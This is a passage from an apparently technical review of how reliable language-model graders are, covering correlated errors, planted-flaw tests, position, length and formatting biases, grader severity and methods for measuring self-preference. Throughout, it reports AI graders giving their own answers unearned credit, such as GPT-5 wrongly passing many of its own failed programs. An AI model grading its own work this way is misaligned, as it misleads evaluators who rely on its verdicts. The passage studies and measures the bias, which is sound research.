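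Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far real graders share their errors. He gave nine models from seven families 1,000 items from each of three datasets. Two of the datasets ask whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the third asks which of two hypotheses better explains some observations. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli took the majority label as correct. He then calculated how strongly the errors of each pair of models correlated, and converted the average into a number of effective votes:

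**effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × average error correlation)**

Nine graders count as anywhere from one vote, if their errors are identical, to nine, if their errors are independent. On the main dataset the average correlation between graders' errors was 0.391, so the nine graders counted as 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of graders would count as fewer than 2.6.

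The majority verdict of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single model's 71.8%. Kohli estimated that nine independent graders with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%, so the panel fell 22 points short. It fell 14.0 and 7.6 points short of the corresponding estimates on the other two datasets, where the best single model beat it. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas they would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time if the errors had been independent.

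Using models from different developers reduced the correlation between their errors only slightly, from about 0.44 for two models from the same family to an average of 0.39 for models from different families. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike, and rewording the prompt made almost no difference.

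These tasks differ from grading long answers, and many of them are ambiguous. Kohli included equal numbers of items with low, medium and high disagreement among the 100 people. When the people were closely divided, a model that disagreed with the majority was not necessarily wrong. Ambiguity does not explain the whole result, though, because the nine models still counted as only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people chose the same label. On RewardBench, where graders choose the better of two answers to a question, they counted as 1.99.

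In Zhong, Wang and colleagues' *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, graders agreed with each other on visual work but not with people. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored screenshots of slides, spreadsheets and other visual work, and their scores correlated at 0.87. When human raters scored 24 of these pieces, the correlation between Claude's scores and theirs was −0.26. Twenty-four pieces are too few to distinguish a negative correlation from none, but the result is no evidence that the graders were measuring what people valued. On 24 pieces of text, the correlation between Claude's scores and the humans' was 0.79.

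In the statin case, the eight graders together ranked Claude Opus 5 first by a wide margin. If their errors correlated as strongly as those in Kohli's main test, the eight would count as about two independent votes. Comparing graders is most useful when they disagree, because if two give opposite verdicts, at least one must be wrong, and the evaluator knows which answers to send to an expert.

### Questions that a program can check

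An evaluator can also test the grader on questions with known answers, such as math or coding problems, and assume that its skill carries over to open-ended ones. The labels are easy to obtain and rarely disputed. Pombal and colleagues did this with instructions that a program can check, such as a ban on commas.

A grader's rank can change with the kind of label it is tested against. *Reliability without Validity* compared 21 graders on MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, and on JudgeBench, where they depend on correctness. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th on the first and 20th on the second, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to 5th. These shifts exaggerate the difference, because 5th and 17th place on MT-Bench were only 0.035 apart in kappa. Kappas on JudgeBench were spread much more widely, from 0.27 to 0.88. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro took the top two places on both.

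Questions with checkable answers are useful for ruling graders out. A model that cannot tell a correct solution from an incorrect one is unlikely to notice a wrong dose in a fluent medical answer. But mathematics problems would not reveal whether a model lacks medical knowledge, or gives too much weight to completeness and too little to safety, so a model that passes may still have these faults.

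### Planted flaws

An evaluator can test a grader without correct labels by damaging an answer and checking whether the mark falls. In the question about yearly tests after weight-loss surgery, for example, one could change "test vitamin B12 every year" to "every ten years". The altered answer is worse than the original, even though the original's exact quality is unknown. The evaluator should also make harmless changes, such as reordering two independent sentences, and check that the mark stays the same, because otherwise a grader that lowered the mark after any change would look excellent.

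*BabelJudge* (2026) automatically damages answers by cutting off the end, shuffling sentences, changing numbers, removing names or repeating sentences as padding. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) pairs edits that should reverse the verdict with rewordings that should not change it. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) puts a false fact into the source passages that a model reads before answering. GPT-5.4 then checks whether the model's answer repeated the false fact, and three graders that see only the original passages try to catch it. One of the three is also GPT-5.4, so it is judged partly against its own reading of the answers, though it knows what the planted fact was only when it writes the labels.

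Chen and colleagues tested subtler changes. Their seven graders had to decide whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. Some edits widened the claim, for example from one region to all regions, and others made it more confident, for example by removing "may". To avoid relying on a model's opinion of what counted as a real change, Chen and colleagues asked three people to compare the sentences without knowing which one was edited. They kept the 246 of 288 edits meant to change the verdict for which most of these annotators agreed that the claim had become stronger or weaker as intended.

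The graders kept the same verdict after 94.5% of harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. They noticed when a quantifier was strengthened, such as "some" to "all", 44.5% of the time, and when a hedge was removed only 21.0% of the time. The low rate for hedges is worrying for medical answers, where the difference between "may reduce" and "reduces" can matter a great deal. The edits often changed only a word or two in a single sentence, so graders do not necessarily miss two-thirds of all errors.

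Planted flaws can show whether a grader detects a particular kind of mistake, but not how it weighs one quality against another when both answers are reasonable. For studying favouritism, they have one advantage over expert samples, because the evaluator can plant the same mistake in every candidate's answers and compare how often the grader detects it.

### Order

Some grading errors don't depend on which model wrote the answer. The simplest is a preference for the first answer shown. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Who Judges Matters*, a study of whether graders favour their own families. Their graders came from four families with downloadable weights, and each judged every pair of candidates on 194 prompts in both orders, for a total of 9,312 verdicts. Swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs. The rate was 78.8% for Gemma 2, 53.4% for Yi 1.5, 47.3% for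 Llama 3.1 and 42.1% for Qwen 2.5.

Random inconsistency cannot explain a grader changing its winner more than 50% of the time when the order of the answers is swapped. Suppose that a grader chooses answer X over answer Y with probability p, whichever comes first, and that its two verdicts are independent. The winner changes if the grader chooses X and then Y, or Y and then X. Each sequence has probability p(1 − p), so the total is 2p(1 − p). This equals ½ − 2(p − ½)², which is at most ½ because a square is never negative. It reaches ½ only when p = ½, meaning the grader is equally likely to choose either answer. The average over questions with different values of p is therefore also at most ½.

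A preference for one position could explain how often Gemma's choice of winner changes when the two answers are swapped. Suppose a grader ignores the content and picks the first answer with probability q. The winner changes whenever the grader picks the same position in both orders, which happens with probability q² + (1 − q)². This is 0.79 for q = 0.88, which matches Gemma's rate, so Awuni and colleagues estimate that Gemma would have to choose the first answer about 88% of the time if position were all that mattered. For Llama and Qwen, the reversal rate alone is not enough to distinguish a preference for one position from ordinary noise.

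These are fairly old models, and the effect is smaller in many newer ones. In *Reliability without Validity*, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the two positions almost equally often, but GPT-5.4 still chose one about 58% of the time. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five graders and calls the bias negligible. One of them was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had one of the strongest preferences in *Reliability without Validity*. The results probably differ because of how the graders were tested. Soumik showed them two identical answers and let them declare a tie, which is easy when the answers are the same. The order may matter more when the answers differ and the choice is hard.

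Recording a tie whenever the swap changes the winner removes the advantage of position but also discards information. On LLMBar, a set of pairs in which one answer is clearly better but the other looks attractive, Soumik found that this rule lowered GPT-4o's agreement with the correct verdict from 73.4% to 62.3%. When a grader ranks eight answers at once, there are too many orders to try. Ansari and colleagues shuffled the answers separately for each grader and question, so that no candidate regularly had the best position. They then estimated the remaining effect of position and subtracted it, which did not change their main result.

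### Length and formatting

To measure the advantage of longer answers, Ansari and colleagues compared how the same grader judged different answers to the same question, accounting for position and for which model wrote each answer. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better out of eight and a mark 0.59 points higher on the 0-to-5 scale. In simulated conversations with patients, the improvement in rank was between 1.66 and 3.00 places.

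Completeness is one of the five criteria, and a longer answer can cover more of what the physician needs, so it may deserve its higher rank. The 1.31 places are an association, and not all of them count as error. To separate length from content, Soumik took 50 answers and had a model expand each to about 2.8 times its length without adding facts. He subtracted the share of verdicts for the shorter answer from the share for the longer one, so a grader unaffected by length would score 0. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answers at −0.12. When the shorter answer was instead a full answer with its ending cut off, all five graders correctly preferred the longer one at least 88% of the time.

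*Reliability without Validity* found almost no correlation between length and verdict on MT-Bench for any of its 21 graders. Its results may conflict with the others because the studies used different questions, rubrics and measures. Padding is also hard to define. Chen and colleagues had planned to use it as a harmless edit, but dropped it because their annotators could not agree on whether the padded sentences still made the same claim. The effect of length seems to depend on both the grader and the task, so an evaluator has to measure it for the particular grader and task being used.

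Formatting had an even larger effect in Soumik's tests. Given the same content with and without markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type), four of the five graders strongly preferred the formatted version. On a sample of 30 pairs, they chose it 73 to 97% of the time, compared with an average of 57% for two human annotators.

A grader can prefer long or heavily formatted answers without recognising who wrote them. If one model family writes answers like these, any grader with these preferences will favour it over other candidates. When the grader belongs to that family, the result can look like a bias towards its own family.

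### Severity

Graders also differ in severity, meaning how strictly they mark all candidates. If one grader gives every answer a point less than another would, the order of the candidates stays the same. In Ansari and colleagues' study, GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers 0.75 points less than the other graders did, but ranked them higher. Its marks were low because it grades strictly, so an evaluator who looked only at marks would wrongly conclude that it was biased against itself.

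A grader's strictness can still distort a comparison. If there is a fixed pass mark, more candidates will fail under a strict grader. A grader may also be stricter on some types of work than on others. In Zhong and colleagues' audit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave text an average of 0.50 out of 1, close to the human average of 0.48, but it gave visual work an average of 0.49, compared with 0.67 from humans. With yes/no criteria, a strict grader can also change the candidates' ranking, because it takes more points from a model whose answers are often borderline. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, therefore checks its results with graders of different strictness.

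The problem is greatest when different graders mark different candidates. Suppose an evaluator uses three graders, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and lets none mark models from its own family. If the OpenAI grader is the strictest, its low marks pull down the averages of the Claude and Gemini models but not the GPT models. The rule meant to prevent favouritism would then give the GPT models an advantage, unless the evaluator compared ranks or corrected the marks statistically for severity.

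## Telling self-preference from a deserved high mark

A grader that ranks its own answers first is not necessarily biased, since a fair grader would do the same if its answers were the best. When Claude Opus 5 graded all eight sets of answers in the statin case, it placed its own above 99.4% of the competing answers, but the other seven graders also put Opus's answers near the top.

Self-preference is the extra credit a grader gives its own answers beyond what their quality earns. The definition doesn't depend on the grader's motives, or on whether it recognises its own writing. The extra credit can also be negative, if a grader marks its own answers down. To measure it, an evaluator has to separate three parts of a mark:

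**mark = quality of the answer + severity of the grader + extra credit if the answer is the grader's own**

### A worked example

Suppose that models A, B and C answer the same questions and then grade each other on a 100-point scale. The true quality of their answers is 80, 70 and 60. Grader A marks at the right level, grader B gives everyone 5 points too few, and grader C gives everyone 5 points too many. Each also adds 4 points to its own answer (in bold):

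| | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | **84** | 70 | 60 |
| Grader B | 75 | **69** | 55 |
| Grader C | 85 | 75 | **69** |

All three have a self-preference of exactly 4 points, but two simple ways of measuring it give wrong results:

| Comparison | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader's mark for itself minus its average mark for the others | +19 | +4 | −11 |
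| Grader's mark for itself minus the other graders' average mark for the same answer | +4 | −3.5 | +11.5 |
| Quality and severity both removed | +4 | +4 | +4 |

Comparing marks within one grader's row confuses self-preference with quality. Grader A gives itself 84 and the others an average of 65, but it deserves 15 of those 19 extra points because its answers are better. Grader C seems biased against itself because its answers are the worst. The comparison gives the correct result for B only because B's quality happens to equal the average of the other two.

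Comparing different graders' marks for the same answer controls for the answer's quality but not for how strict each grader is. Grader B seems to mark its own answers too low because it marks all answers strictly. Grader C marks all answers leniently, which makes its self-preference look almost three times as large as it is.

An evaluator can separate self-preference from answer quality and grader strictness, without knowing the true quality, by comparing two graders on an answer that neither of them wrote. Grader A gives candidate C's answer 60 and grader B gives it 55, so A marks 5 points higher than B. Grader A gives candidate B's answer 70 and grader C gives it 75, so A marks 5 points lower than C. For candidate A's answer, B's mark of 75 and C's mark of 85 both convert to 80 on A's scale. Grader A gave that answer 84, so its estimated self-preference is 4 points.

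This method requires at least three graders. With only A and B, every answer comes from one of the two, and the evaluator can calculate only the sum of their biases: (84 − 70) − (75 − 69) = 8. The method also assumes that a grader is equally strict with every candidate except itself.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim et al., 2026) made this correction with real graders. Ten models each chose 20 of 200 one-sentence story ingredients, such as events and characters, and did this 30 times. The same models then marked all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made each one. Because the models wrote no text, graders could not respond to a familiar writing style. Kimi K2.6 gave its own selections 1.09 points more than those of other models, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B gave its own 0.90 points less. But nearly every other grader also rated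 Kimi's selections among the best.

After Chae and colleagues accounted for quality and severity, the average self-preference was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when they excluded two graders that gave similar marks to almost everything. Such a grader can look biased without favouring itself, because if its own selections are weak, it will mark them higher than other graders do, just as it will everyone else's weak selections.

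Biases in opposite directions can also average out to near zero. When Chae and colleagues kept all ten graders and let the bias differ between them, they found no significant average effect but large differences between graders. The result may not apply to written answers, which give a grader more to recognise or prefer.

### Why rankings remove severity

A grader's severity doesn't change the order of its marks, so it affects neither rankings nor choices between two answers. Ansari and colleagues therefore use ranks for their main measure. They take the average rank an answer gets from the seven graders that didn't write it and subtract the rank it gets from the one that did. The answer's quality cancels out too, because all eight graders are ranking the same answer.

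Claude Opus 5 ranked itself an average of 0.97 places higher than the other graders ranked it. It put itself above 99.4% of competitors, so its average place was about 1.04 in its own rankings and about 2.01 in the others'. Opus deserved a high rank by the other graders' standards, but not as high as the one it gave itself.

The same measure can reveal self-preference in a model that rarely wins. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked its own answer above only 30.2% of competitors, but the other graders ranked its answers an average of 0.73 places lower than it did.

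One drawback of ranks is that the same self-preference affects them less when the candidates are further apart in quality. In the worked example, each grader adds 4 points to its own answer, but the candidates are 10 points apart, so all three graders still rank them A, B, C, and a measure based on ranks would find no bias. If the true qualities were 80, 77 and 74 instead, the same 4 points would lead grader B to put itself first.

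A model that others already rank near the top also has little room to move up. Others placed Opus's answers at 2.01, so it could gain at most 1.01 places, and it gained 0.97. Its tendency to favour itself could be much stronger than 0.97 suggests, so a mid-ranked model with a larger gain isn't necessarily more biased.

A smaller distortion makes the measure overstate self-preference. When a grader moves its own answer up one place, it pushes another answer down one. If all eight graders did this, each would rank its own answer one place too high, and the other seven would rank that answer a seventh of a place too low on average. The measure would then be 1.14 places instead of 1.

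The largest uncertainty is whether the other graders are right. Opus might notice strengths in its own answers that weaker graders miss, in which case it deserves some of the extra place it gives itself in the ranking. Settling this requires reference labels or a substitute for them, because comparing graders with each other is not enough.

### Measuring against a reference verdict

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, use GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, all from outside the tested families, as the reference. They call these models' combined verdicts gold judgments. A grader compares its own answers with another model's, and its self-preference is the share of comparisons it decides in its own favor minus the share it wins under the gold judgments. Spiliopoulou and colleagues instead use a regression with human scores as the reference.

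In one of their comparisons, whether Qwen2.5-72B appears to favour itself depends on the reference. The comparison used 500 questions from AlpacaEval, a set of general requests to chatbots. Qwen preferred its own answer to Llama-3.1-70B's 52.3% of the time. Llama, grading the same pairs, preferred Qwen's answer 50.0% of the time, so by that reference Qwen appears to favour itself by 2.3 points. Qwen's answer won 54.5% of the gold judgments, however, which suggests that Qwen slightly underrated its own answers. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

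The gold judgments are also only a rough standard. On 100 questions, the stronger of two Llama models had a win rate of 66% under the gold judgments and 63% under human annotators' judgments, but the two sets of judgments agreed on only 74% of individual questions. With those win rates, chance alone would produce 54% agreement, so kappa is about 0.43. The method would also miss errors that the three reference models share with the tested grader. It can detect a large bias, but a bias of two or three points is within the error of the reference.

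Chen, Wang and colleagues reported some very large biases, mostly in small models. Qwen2.5-0.5B favoured itself by 41.7 points, while the much larger Qwen2.5-14B favoured itself by only 2.1. They concluded that evaluators should use larger graders. Another explanation for these results is that small models are bad at grading.

### Mistakes that look like favouritism

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, split this kind of bias into two kinds of mistake. A grader can vote for its own answer when it is worse, which gives it unearned credit, or vote against its own answer when it is better, which leaves merit unrecognised. Let Acc be the share of comparisons in which the grader's own answer really is better. Then:

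**bias = (1 − Acc) × unearned credit rate − Acc × (1 − recognised merit rate)**

The unearned credit rate is how often the grader votes for itself when its answer is worse, and the recognised merit rate is how often it does so when its answer is better. With invented numbers for 100 comparisons:

| Grader | Votes for itself when its answer is better | Votes for itself when its answer is worse | Bias |
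|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly accurate, strong answers | 63 of 70 | 12 of 30 | +5 points |
| Tosses a coin, strong answers | 35 of 70 | 15 of 30 | −20 points |
| Tosses a coin, weak answers | 15 of 30 | 35 of 70 | +20 points |

For the mostly accurate grader, Acc is 0.7, the unearned credit rate is 0.4 and the recognised merit rate is 0.9, so the bias is 0.3 × 0.4 − 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.05. In 100 comparisons, it votes for itself 75 times, and its answer is better 70 times. It makes 19 mistakes, voting for 12 of its worse answers and against 7 of its better ones. If it had voted against 12 of its better answers instead of 7, the two kinds of mistake would cancel out and its bias would be zero.

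The coin-tossing graders have no preference, yet one appears strongly biased towards itself and the other against itself. Any grader that often guesses will have this problem. If its answers are usually worse than its opponent's, guessing gives it more wins than it deserves.

#### When a program can check the answers

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured deserved and undeserved votes on tasks with reliable labels: mathematics problems (MATH500), multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) and programming (MBPP+). Eleven graders from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of the same seven opponents. To see which votes were deserved, the researchers looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

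Models that solved more problems were also better graders, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 on the three tasks. They chose their own answers more often too, and those answers were usually correct. When the models chose their own answers on MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B was correct 96.6% of the time and Llama-3.3-70B 95.2%. On the other two tasks, these two models were correct between 81% and 89% of the time when they chose their own answers.

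The same graders did badly when their own answer was wrong. When only the opponent's answer was correct, Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own 86% of the time on MATH500 and 73% on MMLU. Stronger models tended to do this more than weaker ones, at least on these two tasks.

These results are compatible because a strong model is rarely wrong. Suppose its answer is the correct one in 96 of 100 such pairs, and it votes for its own answer in all 96. If it also votes for its own answer in 3 of the other 4 pairs, then 96 of its 99 votes for itself, or 97%, are deserved. But it has still chosen wrongly in three-quarters of the pairs where its opponent was correct.

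On a leaderboard, a strong grader's self-preference may change the totals only slightly for tasks it does well. The risk is greater on questions it handles poorly, where its verdicts are also the hardest to check.

#### Another model's wrong answer as a control

Even an 86% rate of unearned votes does not prove that a grader favours itself, because a model that gets a mathematics problem wrong may be unable to tell a right solution from a wrong one, whoever wrote them. To control for this, Roytburg and colleagues looked at questions on which the grader's answer had lost to an opponent's, and found other models whose answers had lost to the same opponent on the same question. The grader then compared one of these losing answers with the opponent's winning answer.

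A grader's votes for its own losing answers can be compared with its votes on pairs that are about as hard to judge but include none of its own answers. If it votes for its own losing answers 40% of the time and for other models' losing answers 36% of the time, only the 4-point difference can count as self-preference.

With this control, the apparent bias of Qwen2.5-0.5B disappears. Roytburg and colleagues reanalysed the data published by Chen, Wang and colleagues and found that the model voted for its own losing answers 49.8% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would. Its rate for other models' losing answers differed by only 0.2 points. The earlier bias figure of 41.7 points is about what a grader would get by tossing a coin if its own answers deserved to win 8% of comparisons. The advice to use larger graders may still be good, but because they grade better, not because small ones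 favour themselves.

Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies with the control, using 37,448 comparisons, and report that only 51% of the initial findings remained statistically significant. Self-preference was zero or negative in 44% of the experiments. They attribute an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to the grader's uncertainty.

The 89.6% figure is a reduction in how often graders vote for their own losing answers, which a grader that guesses will do about half the time. The reduction can exceed 100% if a grader votes for other models' losing answers more often than its own. On MATH500, for example, the average reduction of 98.8% combines figures from 63% to 118%, so an average can be close to 100% even if some graders remain clearly biased.

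On MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own losing answers 54.1% of the time in this replication, and 20.0 percentage points of that remained after the control, although this rests on only 20 cases. On MMLU, seven of the eleven graders still showed significant self-preference after the control. Within the Qwen2.5 family, self-preference increased with size, from 2.8 points for the 3B model to 19.3 for the 72B model. The gold-judgment study found the opposite pattern, but the increase fits the finding of Chen, Wei and colleagues that strong models defend their own mistakes more.

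The two teams also disagree about whether reasoning helps. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that graders chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned before giving a verdict. Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit when they used the control. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B's self-preference rose from 9.4 points without reasoning to 18.9 with it.

The control is imperfect too, because two answers can lose to the same opponent without being equally bad. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only answers with the same mistake as the grader's own, and separately by using only models of similar ability. Both checks gave similar but less precise results. Another weakness is that on open-ended tasks, other language models label which answer lost, and those labels may be wrong.

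An evaluator who wants a fair ranking should also care about some of the advantage that the control removes, even if it isn't self-preference. Suppose a grader wrongly treats a drug as safe in pregnancy. It will accept that mistake in anyone's answer, so comparison with a control answer containing the same mistake would show no self-preference. But the grader's own answers will contain the mistake more often than other models' answers do, so it will still gain marks it did not earn.

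### Comparing answers of equal quality

Another way to control for quality is to pair answers that are equally good, so that a fair grader should have no reason to prefer its own. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, did this with 20 models and 100 AlpacaEval questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the 20, marked every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers to the same question counted as equal if their average marks were within 0.25 points of each other.

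Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good answers from other models. It saw every pair in both orders, and a vote for itself counted only if it chose its own answer both times. As a baseline, Yang and colleagues had the same model compare pairs of equally good answers by other models, with one answer in each pair designated in advance as the target, and measured how often it chose the target in both orders. They subtracted this baseline from the share of votes the model gave itself.

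Eight models significantly favoured themselves, nine significantly favoured others, and three showed no significant bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat consistently chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, for a self-preference of +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%, for a self-preference of −0.229.

However, seven of the 20 were poor graders. When one answer was at least 2.5 points better, they chose it less than 80% of the time, and four of them did little better than chance. The other 13 were better at recognising the stronger answer, but this did not guarantee fairness. Six favoured themselves by more than 0.08, four favoured others by more than 0.08, and three were in between.

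These results depend on whether the answers were equal in quality. The marks from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed by 0.54 points on average, twice the tolerance for calling two answers equal. Yang and colleagues had three experts sort 1,000 answers into groups of similar quality, concentrating on close cases. The experts' groups matched the automatic classification for 79.8% of pairs. The main conclusions also held with stricter and looser tolerances.

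Consistent errors by the two reference graders would be more serious than random ones. If they overrated Claude's answers, for example, a fair grader would prefer the other answer in many of the supposedly equal pairs, and Claude would look biased against itself. This could partly explain the negative result for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ansari and colleagues, who used medical questions and other reference graders, found that its successor, Claude Sonnet 5, favoured itself.

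The calculation does not support Yang and colleagues' claim that subtracting the baseline removes general preferences, such as a liking for long answers. The baseline corrects only for how often a grader changes its choice when the order changes. The target in each baseline pair is arbitrary, so even a grader with a strong preference for length would choose the target about half the time. If a grader always preferred the longer answer and always wrote the longest one, it would choose its own answer in every pair and the target in half of the baseline pairs, giving a self-preference of +0.5. That result fits the definition, because the grader does give itself credit it hasn't earned, but it doesn't show that the grader prefers its own answers for any reason other than length.

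#### Judging one dimension at a time

Yang and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias by changing the prompt. To limit the halo effect, they had graders choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer that won most of these five comparisons was the overall winner.

This reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% in the four models tested, all of which had strongly favoured their own answers. The graders still did about as well on pairs with a clear difference in quality. Asking them to explain their reasoning before giving a single overall verdict did not reliably reduce the bias, and sometimes made it slightly worse.

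Most of the improvement came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose self-preference fell by 69.9%, from 0.307 to about 0.09. The average reduction was 31.5%, so the other three (DeepSeek-V3.2 and two Gemma 3 models) improved by only about 10 to 19% on average. The exact figure depends on whether 31.5% is the average of the four percentage reductions or the reduction in the average bias. Having a grader choose separately on each dimension is easy to try, but an evaluator would need to measure the effect on that particular grader before relying on it.

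## How much current graders favour their own answers

Each of the eight graders in the statin case ranked its own answers higher than the other seven graders ranked them. Over the 620 questions, Ansari and colleagues found an average difference of 1.22 places (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). That is about 17% of the seven places an answer can move in a list of eight.

The graders differed widely. In the table, the win rate is the share of competing answers that a grader ranked below its own, and the average places follow from the win rate and the difference in rank:

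| Grader | Average place it gave itself | Average place the others gave it | Difference in rank | Win rate | Difference in marks (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 | 89.5% | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 | 93.7% | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 | 73.7% | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 | 99.4% | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 | 30.2% | +0.64 |
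| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 | 56.8% | +0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 | 59.8% | −0.09 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 | 18.8% | 0.00 |

If GPT-5.6 Sol were the only grader, a mid-ranked model would finish near the top. The two OpenAI models had the largest differences, and OpenAI's models are also the most common graders in medical studies.

The other two measures, win rates and marks, rank the graders differently, because win rates also depend on the quality of the answers and marks also depend on how strict the grader is. By win rate, Opus looks the most biased and the Qwen models the least.

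Terra's marks suggest a bias against its own answers. Opus barely raised its own marks, partly because the eight graders together gave its answers 23.11 points out of 25, which left little room for an increase.

Strictness cancels out in the average over all eight graders, because every grader is compared with every other. In the worked example with graders A, B and C, the misleading figures of +4, −3.5 and +11.5 average to the true value of 4. The eight differences in the table average +0.17 on the 0-to-5 scale, or about 0.85 points out of 25. The five models between Opus and the two Qwens were within 1.24 points of each other, so a 0.85-point bonus could easily change their order.

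### Can all the graders be right about themselves?

The physician review was unfinished, so Ansari and colleagues could compare graders only with each other. Any one grader might therefore be right about its own answers.

However, the graders can't all be right. The places in a ranking of eight add up to 36 (1 + 2 + … + 8), but the average places that the eight graders gave themselves add up to about 27.5. Whatever the correct ranking is, the graders together ranked themselves about 8.5 places too high, or 1.07 each on average. Physicians' verdicts could show which graders overrate themselves, and by how much, but would not change this average.

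Studies with human labels have found the bias too. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), people and twelve graders compared the same 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. In nine of twelve combinations of a grader and a related candidate, the grader chose the candidate's answers more often than people and unrelated graders did, mainly when judging overall quality and how natural the answer sounded.

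### Names, specialties and relatives

When Ansari and colleagues showed the graders the models' names on 200 of the questions, the average difference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15, so hiding names evidently does not remove most of the bias.

Chae and colleagues found a much clearer effect with a different kind of label. They showed graders a selection of story ingredients and described it as either "your own selection" or the work of another language model, regardless of who had made it. All ten graders gave higher marks when the selection was labelled as their own, by an average of 0.43 points on the 7-point scale. The two results may differ because "your own selection" explicitly identifies the work as the grader's, while the label "GPT-5.6 Sol" does so only if the grader can identify itself as that model.

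The label's effect also depends on what the grader is assessing. In a follow-up with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall marks by 0.20 points on a 10-point scale but lowered marks for feasibility by 0.12.

Medical specialty made little difference to self-preference in Ansari and colleagues' data. The preference ranged from 0.91 places in radiology to 1.54 in family medicine, a spread that could be due to chance.

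Ansari and colleagues also found that graders ranked their own family's two answers an average of 1.27 places higher than graders from other families did. This figure includes each grader's rank for its own answer, so Ansari and colleagues say it cannot show whether graders also favour the other answer from their family.

Together with the main result, the family figure suggests that graders also favour their relatives' answers. Let *a* be how many places higher a grader puts its own answer than unrelated graders do, and *b* the same for its relative's answer. If the family figure is a simple average of the two, (*a* + *b*) ÷ 2 = 1.27. The main result compares a grader with the seven others, one of which is its relative, so *a* − *b* ÷ 7 = 1.22. Solving these equations gives about 1.39 places for a grader's own answer and 1.16 for its relative's.

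### Simulated consultations

The effect was about half as large when the models held conversations with simulated patients. Ansari and colleagues took 200 scenarios from MedSP1000, a dataset built from published teaching cases. Each of the eight models played the physician, while a Mistral model from outside the four families played the patient. The graders then ranked the eight conversations for each scenario after two, four, six and eight turns.

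Self-preference averaged between 0.53 and 0.62 places, with no clear trend as the conversations grew longer. The two GPT models again had the highest averages, at 0.89 and 0.84 places, well below their figures for single answers.

Qwen 3.5 122B's conversations ranked first of the eight after two turns but last after eight, and its win rate when it graded itself fell from 72.6% to 29.9%. Its self-preference changed much less, staying between 0.38 and 0.62 places at every conversation length.

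Each model wrote one answer or held one conversation per item, and each grader judged it once under each condition. The results therefore don't show how much a grader's self-preference would vary if the experiment were repeated.

### Criteria that graders pass by mistake

Pombal and colleagues could check their graders more directly, because on two of their three benchmarks a program decided which criteria an answer met. Twelve models served as both candidates and graders. For each grader, Pombal and colleagues took the criteria that an answer failed and counted how often the grader wrongly marked them as met. They then calculated a ratio:

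**ratio = error rate on the grader's own answers ÷ average error rate on unrelated models' answers**

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Models from the grader's own family don't count as unrelated, because favouritism towards them would increase the denominator and hide some of the bias.

The most extreme result came from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems with hidden tests. GPT-5's own programs failed 337 tests, and GPT-5 as a grader wrongly passed 128 of those failures, or 38%. Its average error rate on unrelated models' programs was 1.9%. The ratio of the two rates is 20.15, with a confidence interval of 16.57 to 24.58.

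Although GPT-5's ratio was 20, favouring its own programs raised its score by only 2.1 percentage points. If it had been as accurate about its own failed tests as about other models', it would have wrongly passed about 6 of them instead of 128, a difference of 122 out of 5,685 tests. The same calculation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives 2.0 points, although its ratio was only 1.78. Sonnet made more mistakes about all models' programs, which lowered its ratio, and its own programs failed more tests, which gave it more chances to err in its own favour.

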